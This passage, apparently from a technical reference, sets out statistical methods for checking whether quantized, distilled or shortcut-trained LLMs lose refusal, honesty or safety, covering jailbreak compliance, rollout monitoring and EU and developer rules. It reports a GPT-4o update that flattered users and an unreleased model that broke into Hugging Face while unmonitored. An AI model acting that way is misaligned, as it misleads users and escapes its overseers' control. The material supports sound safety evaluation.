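Random errors of the same size had little effect on average, so size alone doesn't explain the shifts. Reversing the rounding error reversed the estimated direction of the shifts, and enlarging the error made them larger. Together, these results make a good case that the particular pattern of rounding was the cause. Neither result with the reversed error is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the real build's.

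The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Its six random versions produced shifts from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8, almost half of the real shift. Six random versions are also too few to show the full range of shifts that could occur by chance.

Results from other 4-bit formats fit the same explanation. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's, and a Q4_K_M build shifted neither model. A test of one 4-bit build is therefore weak evidence about another build of the same model. Checking text prediction wouldn't have revealed the change either. With half the error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost as well as the original, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

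An auditor doesn't need matched perturbations to approve or reject a build, because the paired comparison already shows whether the build's behaviour changed. Matched perturbations are useful when a developer wants to know whether a result will apply to other builds.

### The dispute over churn

Some researchers see churn as damage that doesn't show up in averages. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized versions of ten models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score did not change significantly. When the original model was uncertain about an answer, quantization changed it 10% to 20% of the time, compared with less than 2% for confident answers on most of the question sets.

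The study also found that opposite changes for different groups of people can cancel out. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. The study's largest fall (14.1%) and largest rise (18.6%) come from two different models, so they don't show a gap that large within a single model.

Kübler and colleagues argue against using churn as a criterion, criticising a 2024 proposal by Dutta and colleagues to treat a model as degraded once 5% of its answers have changed. Rerunning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or moving it to other software or hardware, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores with no real loss. Two 8-bit versions had almost the same churn, but the one with 8.7% was as accurate as the original, while the one with 9.0% was 0.8 points less accurate, a drop that McNemar's test clearly detected.

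The evidence favours Kübler and colleagues' narrow claim that churn does not measure harm. The two 4-bit builds in Kaya's study with 18% churn differed in safety, as only one became less safe. The 21% figure is also probably too high as a measure of real changes. It comes from long conversations, where one different word can alter everything after it, and Hua and colleagues found that their automatic grader over-reported changes on some of the open-ended sets.

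But the warning about groups still applies. Developers can address this by calculating the shift separately for each category they care about, choosing the categories before the test. Searching for the worst category afterwards is misleading because, with 20 categories of 100 prompts each and 20% churn, the largest shift would typically be nine or ten points by chance alone.

Churn also matters for individual prompts. If a cheaper version newly answers one request about a weapon and newly refuses another, the shift is zero, but someone can now get an answer that the full-cost version withheld. People should read every new failure in the most serious categories and rerun those prompts on both versions to see which failures recur. Even if 300 prompts produce no new failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

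### Why training shortcuts need repeated runs

Quantization starts from one finished model, so a paired test can show whether the quantized version is worse than the original. A training shortcut produces a model from a separate run, and some of the difference between the two models would have appeared even if the developer had repeated the full-cost training. A paired test of the two finished models can show which is safer, but not whether the shortcut caused the difference or whether the next model trained that way would be as safe.

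Safety results can differ a lot between training runs of the same setup. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions five times per setting, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of harmful instructions after one run and 82% after another. Some of that gap came from random sampling of the replies, but a developer who trained each version only once could have mistaken all of it for the effect of a shortcut.

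Suppose the compliance rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the developer trains three models with the shortcut and three without. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 1.22 points. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, or ±3.4 points. Testing on more prompts can't narrow the interval, because it only measures the same six models more precisely. Five runs per version would reduce the interval to ±2.2 points, and ten would reduce it to ±1.4.

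This makes a tight margin hard to meet. With three runs of each version and no measured difference, a one-sided test can rule out only losses larger than 2.6 points. A 2-point margin needs at least five runs of each version, and with only five, the measured loss must be close to zero.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points is plausible for the rate of harmful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-8B with two seeds each, and the largest gap in unsafe responses between seeds was 2.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6. Over-refusal varied more, and the 8-point gap between seeds mentioned earlier implies a standard deviation of 5.7, which would put the interval for three runs per side at almost ±13 points. Both gaps are the largest among many checkpoints, so typical variation is smaller.

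Studies of accuracy give even more discouraging numbers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between RL runs and calculated that each side of a comparison would need 16 runs to confirm a 5-point gain and about 99 to confirm a 2-point one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, changing the seed affected scores more than any change to the data or training recipe did. Because repeating a large run 99 times is impractical, a developer can use smaller models for the repeated runs, accept a wider margin, or admit that the effect of the shortcut is unknown.

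The standard deviation has to come from separate training runs. *What Broke & Why* warns against using the variation between prompts or between repeated tests of one model, which is often smaller and doesn't measure how much results differ from one training run to another.

All the runs should start from the same pretrained model, because separate pretraining runs can leave models vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of each of 75 pretrained 1-billion-parameter models the same safety training with different seeds. The correlation between two models' failure rates on each prompt was 0.984 if they came from the same pretraining run and 0.811 if they came from separate runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of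 pairs from the same pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs from separate runs.

A set of jailbreaks that works on one post-trained model should therefore remain useful for testing another from the same base. The overall failure rate was less stable than the set of prompts the models failed on, and the seed for safety training accounted for 19% of the variation in that rate. The experiment had no RL stage, and its seeds changed only the order of the training examples. RL runs may differ more, because each generates its own training data.

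### Many tests at once

A developer who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Holm correction limits the overall risk to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance) with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Kaya used it for the three models in the first setting, and Qwen2.5-3B's result remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.0019. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 tests roughly doubles the number of prompts needed, because stricter thresholds require more data.

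If the cheaper version must pass every non-inferiority test, adding tests can't raise the risk of approving a bad version, so no correction for multiple tests is needed. But each added test makes a good version more likely to fail at least one. With eight independent tests and an 80% chance of passing each, a version with no loss on any of them has only a 17% chance of passing them all. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,200 prompts per test instead of 1,550, assuming 10% churn and a 2-point margin.

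Kübler and colleagues compare several ways to combine results from multiple benchmarks into one statistical test. Pooling all the changes works best when a loss is spread across the benchmarks. A test based on the largest standardized drop works better when the loss is confined to one benchmark. For one 8-bit model with an overall loss of 0.11 points, the largest-drop test detected a loss and the pooled test did not.

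Pooling harmful and harmless requests in a safety test could make a version that refused more of both appear unchanged. Pooling models can also hide a problem, as Kaya's results show. Across all three models in the first setting, 138 labels changed towards complying and 112 away from it. The difference was not significant, although Qwen2.5-3B had clearly become less safe.

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of error. A developer who keeps adding prompts until the cheaper version passes will eventually approve some versions that should have failed. Developers should either fix the number of prompts in advance or use a stricter threshold designed for continuous checking. In Kotawala's leaderboard example, that threshold required 2.15 times as many questions.

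Trying many builds and keeping the one that looks best creates a similar bias, because chance probably helped the best-looking build. Kaya used 200 development prompts to choose which jailbreak result to confirm, then tested on 400 new ones. Llama-3.2-3B's shift shrank from −14.5 to −10.3 points, and Qwen3-4B's shrank from +10.0 to +3.8, which was no longer significant after correction. The final comparison should therefore use prompts that weren't used to choose the build.

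### Changes that add up

A developer who compares each new version only with the one before it can lose a lot of safety without failing a test. Five changes that each lower the safety score by 1.5 points would all be within a 2-point margin, but together they would lower it by 7.5. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with the original full-cost version and set a limit on the total loss. That requires keeping the original model and rerunning it with the current grader.

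The safety loss from several small changes isn't always the sum of their separate losses. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. None of the tasks was harmful, yet plain fine-tuning left both models more likely to comply with harmful requests than before. Much of the variation in the final result depended on which task came last. Because the study tested new tasks and not compute-saving shortcuts, it shows only that the order of changes can matter.

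To measure how two shortcuts interact, a developer can train four versions: one with neither shortcut, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose each shortcut alone raises harmful compliance by 1 point, but the two together raise it by 5. Testing each shortcut separately would miss the extra 3 points caused by the combination. An interaction is harder to measure than the effect of one shortcut because it is calculated from four versions' results instead of two. If each version's result has the same independent error, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs of each version as detecting a single shortcut's effect of the same size.

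## Deciding whether to release the cheaper version

Test results alone rarely settle whether to release a cheaper version, because it can pass on helpfulness, fail on honesty and have unclear results on refusal. The choice is easier if the developer has already decided how much testing each kind of change needs and what will happen if a result is unclear.

### Minimum testing for each kind of change

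The table is this reference's synthesis of the evidence in earlier sections, not a published standard. The short set and the release set are the 1,000-prompt and 5,000-prompt sets suggested earlier. They determine which behaviours the developer tests, but testing for a 2-point margin will usually require more harmful requests than either set contains.

| Change | Minimum before release | Reason |
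|---|---|---|
| New serving software, same weights and precision | Short set, plus a null comparison | Individual replies change, but the changes usually cancel out |
| Weights at 8 bits or Q4_K_M | Short set on the exact file; release set if a result is unclear or the model has more than 8 billion parameters | Most audits found small shifts, but they covered few larger models |
| Other 4-bit formats, fewer than 4 bits, or a compressed key-value cache | Release set on the exact build and cache setting | Some builds lost most of their refusals, in several cases with no drop in quality scores |
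| Stale or low-precision rollouts in RL | Release set, plus repeated small-scale runs the first time | Limited searches found no measurements of refusal or honesty |
| Regenerating only part of a dataset | Release set, scored separately for topics with old and new responses | Old harmful answers and old guesses can survive the selection |
| Ending RL early or capping response length | Release set, plus one full-length run at a smaller scale with safety tests throughout | Safety can improve after headline scores level off |
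| Distilling a larger model | Release set on both student and teacher, plus a small-scale comparison with full post-training | The student may never see refusals of some kinds of request |
| Several changes together | Release set on the combination, compared with the original full-cost version | Losses can add up or interact |

A release that is hard to undo justifies more testing. People keep copies of downloadable weights after a developer withdraws them, so any version released that way needs to be tested on the release set first. A trial with a few dozen employees is easier to undo, so it can start after testing on the short set.

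### A worked case

Suppose a company serves a 32-billion-parameter chat model at 16 bits, using 1,000 GPU-hours a day. An engineer proposes a 4-bit build that would do the same work in 600. Before testing, the company sets margins of 1 point for lost helpfulness, 2 points for extra harmful answers and 2 points for extra false answers. The results below are invented.

The 4-bit build is about as helpful as the original. The original succeeds on 80.0% of 6,000 ordinary tasks and the 4-bit build on 80.1%. The two versions get different results on 10% of the tasks, and at that rate the test rules out a drop in the success rate of more than 0.6 percentage points.

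The refusal results are inconclusive. Out of 500 harmful requests, the 4-bit build complies with 28 that the original refuses, and refuses 22 that the original complies with. Its compliance rate is therefore 1.2 points higher, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. But the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 3.5 points, which is more than the non-inferiority test allows, so the build fails the test.

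The 4-bit build does slightly worse than the original on honesty. Out of 1,000 factual questions, 65 got a false answer only from the 4-bit build and 35 only from the original, a difference of 3 percentage points. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 200 tries. The 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the loss is almost certainly real, although it could still be inside the 2-point margin. Of the 30 net extra false answers, 26 are to questions that have no answer, which suggests that the 4-bit build guesses more often.

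The company has five choices.

| Choice | Problem that remains | Daily saving (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Release the 4-bit build now | More false answers, and possibly more harmful ones | 400 |
| Test the 4-bit build further | More false answers | None until it passes |
| Repair it by using 8 bits | The new build needs its own tests | 250 |
| Restrict it to summarizing and editing | Refusal is still unresolved | 160 |
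| Reject the change | None | 0 |

If the company released the build now, it would be ignoring its own margin for honesty. If users' questions resembled the test questions, the build would give about 30,000 more false answers per million questions. The unchanged helpfulness score does not make up for that, because the company set a separate margin for honesty so that gains elsewhere couldn't hide a loss.

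Further testing could settle the question of refusal. If the two versions are equal, about 1,550 new harmful requests would probably be enough. If the true loss is the measured 1.2 points, the company would need about 9,700. It would have to set the number of new requests in advance and analyze them separately from the original test. More testing would measure the honesty loss more precisely but wouldn't fix it.

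Limiting the cheaper version to tasks that work on text the user supplies, such as editing, would avoid many of the questions it answers by guessing. These tasks make up 40% of the traffic in this example. However, the software that sorts requests will make mistakes, and a user who wants a harmful answer can disguise the request as an editing task.

The company chooses to repair the 4-bit build. Most of the repair methods described earlier target refusal, so it increases the precision to 8 bits instead. It tests the 8-bit build on new harmful requests and new factual questions, 1,600 of each. On 34 of the requests, only the 8-bit build complies, and on 32, only the original does. On 42 of the questions, only the 8-bit build gives a false answer, and on 36, only the original does. The largest losses compatible with these results are 1.0 percentage points on refusal and 1.3 on honesty. Helpfulness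 is flat again. People read the 34 new harmful answers and find none in the most serious categories. The company then rejects the 4-bit build and approves the 8-bit one for a gradual rollout.

### Testing compute and compute saved

In the worked case, testing takes little compute. Kadadekar's audit, which used small models, generated and graded 468 replies per GPU-hour. If the 32-billion-parameter model is ten times slower, running 9,700 requests through both versions takes about 410 GPU-hours, roughly what the 4-bit build would save in a day. Writing and checking thousands of new harmful requests would probably cost more than running them.

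Testing a training shortcut takes more compute, because the developer has to train models for the comparison. Suppose a shortcut saves 30% of an RL run the size of Olmo 3's 113,000-hour extension, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. At the same assumed speed, running the release set on two large models takes about 1,070 GPU-hours. Training five small models with the shortcut and five without takes another 1,500, if each run takes the 150 GPU-hours that Shi and colleagues needed to train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters for 200 steps. Testing those ten models takes about 530. The total is 3,100 GPU-hours, or 9% of the saving. This is a minimum, because short runs can miss effects that appear later in training.

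The same comparison isn't worth running for a small project. The RL run for the 8-billion-parameter Cantonese model took 441 GPU-hours, so a 30% saving would be about 130 GPU-hours. Five full runs and five shortened ones would use nearly 30 times that amount. A small team should keep the full method unless it can apply the test results to many later models or use published results for the same base model and recipe.

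### What the EU Code asks of a changed version

The most detailed published rules on changed versions of a model are in the European Union's Code of Practice, which gives AI companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules, including by recalling models, from 2 August 2026.

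The safety chapter's drafters assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁴, so the company in the worked case would probably not have to follow the chapter.

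Under EU rules, a cheaper version usually counts as part of the original model if the same company makes it. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines a model as covering many versions, including those with different safety measures. A risk assessment must cover the most advanced versions and any that people use widely. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, explains that later development by the same company is part of the same model's lifecycle. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the duties extend to changes made after release.

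CADE reports in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* that someone who modifies another company's model may take on the legal duties of a provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantization uses a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes a 4-bit copy of another company's model would be unlikely to meet this threshold, even if the copy answered most of the requests that the original refused.

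Under the Code, a developer has to update its safety report if a change materially undermines the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. One example is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or behavioural tendencies (which the Code calls "propensities"). If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version. Lighter, automated tests are enough at other points, such as a new stage of development, and the developer can reuse earlier assessments that still apply.

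Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the evaluations in a full assessment. In the worked case, a four-week delay would postpone savings of 7,000 GPU-hours, far more than the tests would use.

Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces the work for a version that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication, and the developer must know enough about how it works. The new version has to meet three conditions for each risk:

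1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in safety measures, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

A version that qualifies doesn't need to be evaluated by outside experts, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

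The second condition is a poor test for the shortcuts in this reference. It assumes that a less capable model is less dangerous, and a quantized model will often score the same as the original or slightly lower. Under a literal reading, even a drop in a refusal score would meet the condition. The third condition could catch lost refusals, because the chapter lists training a model to refuse as a safety measure. But it depends on what the developer knows or could foresee, and a developer that has not tested refusal will not know that it fell. Published audits make such losses easier to foresee, at least for aggressive quantization. The appendix also requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, so an auditor can reasonably ask for a paired refusal test.

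The chapter targets very serious harm and requires every covered developer to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It lists a tendency to "hallucinate" and discriminatory bias only as possible sources of such risks. A 3-point rise in false answers to ordinary questions, or a small rise in compliance with requests for something like a fake parking permit, would probably not trigger any action under the chapter. A developer that wants to protect users from these regressions needs its own release rule.

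METR, which evaluates AI models, has published a free template for following the chapter (METR, 2025). The template has sections on similarly safe models, monitoring and report updates.

### Developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires new tests for any release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. This includes updated and distilled models whose capability rises unexpectedly. A footnote adds that a model distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below the "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable.

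The framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the exemption makes sense for its purpose, but an auditor can't learn anything from the exemption about ordinary refusal or honesty. The capability tests can't show that a shortcut has weakened refusal either. They are designed to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

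The footnote doesn't cover copies of models above the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates the Astra model at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity. For such models, the framework allows developers to cite jailbreak resistance as evidence that a release is safe. If a 4-bit copy refused less often, that evidence would no longer hold for it.

These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. A limited search found no published replacement.

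In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it meets legal requirements. It says only that OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The Code excuses a developer from a six-monthly report update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it has access to and can act on) have not changed, but OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities. A model that had become less honest but no more capable would therefore meet OpenAI's condition for skipping the update but not the Code's.

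Anthropic's and Google's 2024 policies called for new assessments after a fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute, or after several months of accumulated fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these policies. A compute-saving shortcut would rarely meet conditions like these.

### Regressions that passed release checks

Release tests can miss a loss of honesty, as OpenAI's did with a GPT-4o update in 2025. The company released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI, offline tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down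 ratings, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial separately.

Although that update was not an attempt to save compute, it is relevant to shortcuts because the developer had good average scores and no test for the behaviour that got worse. The trial also measured what users liked, which often includes flattery.

Efficiency played a larger part in three overlapping bugs that Anthropic described in September 2025, which had made some of Claude's replies worse over the previous weeks. The first, a routing error unrelated to saving compute, sent some requests to servers configured for longer conversations. The second came from an optimization meant to speed up serving and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. In the third, a compiler fault sometimes caused a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable next tokens to return the wrong ones.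 Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

Anthropic's tests had missed the three bugs, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The weights had not changed, so a test of the model file could not have found any of them. The account concerned the general quality of replies and is not evidence that the bugs made Claude less likely to refuse or less honest.

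### Gradual rollout and monitoring

Because release tests can miss a regression, the developer should give the cheaper version to a small share of users first. Samwald and colleagues list this as an example of a safety measure, in which the developer widens access as monitoring results come in. The developer should assign users to the two versions at random and compare them over the same period. If it compares this week's cheaper version with last week's original, a change in what people ask about could look like a change in the model.

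Rare failures take time to detect. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 2 in 10,000 conversations with the original as harmful, and the developer wants to notice if the rate doubles. The number of conversations needed with each version is about

6.18 × (0.0002 + 0.0004) / 0.0002² ≈ 93,000.

If the service handles a million conversations a day, a 1% rollout takes just over nine days to reach that number of conversations, and a 10% rollout takes one. A quiet first day at 1% is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to widen access. The calculation assumes that conversations are independent. If a few users each try many jailbreaks, the rollout would need to run longer.

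User feedback helps find faults that annoy people, such as over-refusal. It is much worse at finding harmful compliance, because the person who asked usually wanted the answer. Users may even rate flattering replies more highly. The developer should therefore also grade a random sample of replies from both versions, within its privacy rules, and regularly run the short test set on the live service to cover the routing, software and cache settings that users actually get. Frequent testing produces false alarms, so the developer should repeat the test immediately after a poor result, before withdrawing the model.

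OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

Continuous monitoring can offset some of the compute a shortcut saves. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system examines the model's internal activations at every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to compute. The company uses it to catch dangerous actions by its most capable models, not small drops in refusal. But if a shortcut cut serving compute by 40%, and only the version using the shortcut needed monitoring that added 20%, the net saving would be 28%.

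A monitor built for the original may also work less well on the cheaper version. One that reads activations would need recalibrating for a distilled student, whose activations are different, and the developer should check it on quantized builds too. The developer also shouldn't exempt the cheaper version from monitoring by assuming it behaves like the original. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to the company's chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin's report doesn't link the breach to a compute-saving change.

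### Rollback and the log of changes

Before the rollout, the developer should decide what would make it withdraw the cheaper version and who can order the withdrawal at any hour. A single confirmed new failure in a serious category, such as weapons, could be enough. A gradual loss could lead to withdrawal once it is confirmed to exceed the margin.

Rollback also needs spare capacity. In the worked case, the 8-bit build frees 250 GPU-hours a day, or about ten GPUs running around the clock. If the company gives those GPUs to another project on the first day, it can't quickly return all its users to the original model. It should count the saving only after the rollout is complete and there has been time for monitoring to find problems.

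A developer that used a shortcut in training may have no version trained without it to return to. It then has to keep the previous released model ready to serve, along with that model's system prompt and software settings. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can at most publish a warning and a corrected file.

Each approved change needs an entry in a permanent log, recording:

- the exact model file, software, cache precision and system prompt
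- the data used for any retraining or calibration
- the margins, the results and the largest loss that the tests could not rule out
- the measured loss compared with both the previous version and the original full-cost version
- the other builds that the developer tried and rejected
- who approved the change, and what would reverse the decision

Comparing the cheaper version with the original lets the company enforce its limit on total loss. If the limit is a 3-point drop in the refusal rate and earlier changes have already caused a 1.9-point drop, the company should reject an 8-bit cache that would lower the rate by another 1.3 points, or undo an earlier change to stay within the limit.

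The person who approves a change should not be the one whose budget benefits from it. The Code similarly suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also be responsible for research or products. It also asks developers to record key decisions, and to keep documentation of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A log of shortcuts would fit well in this documentation. The developer would then have to consider a change to rollouts or run length before using the compute, while it could still do the run without the shortcuts.
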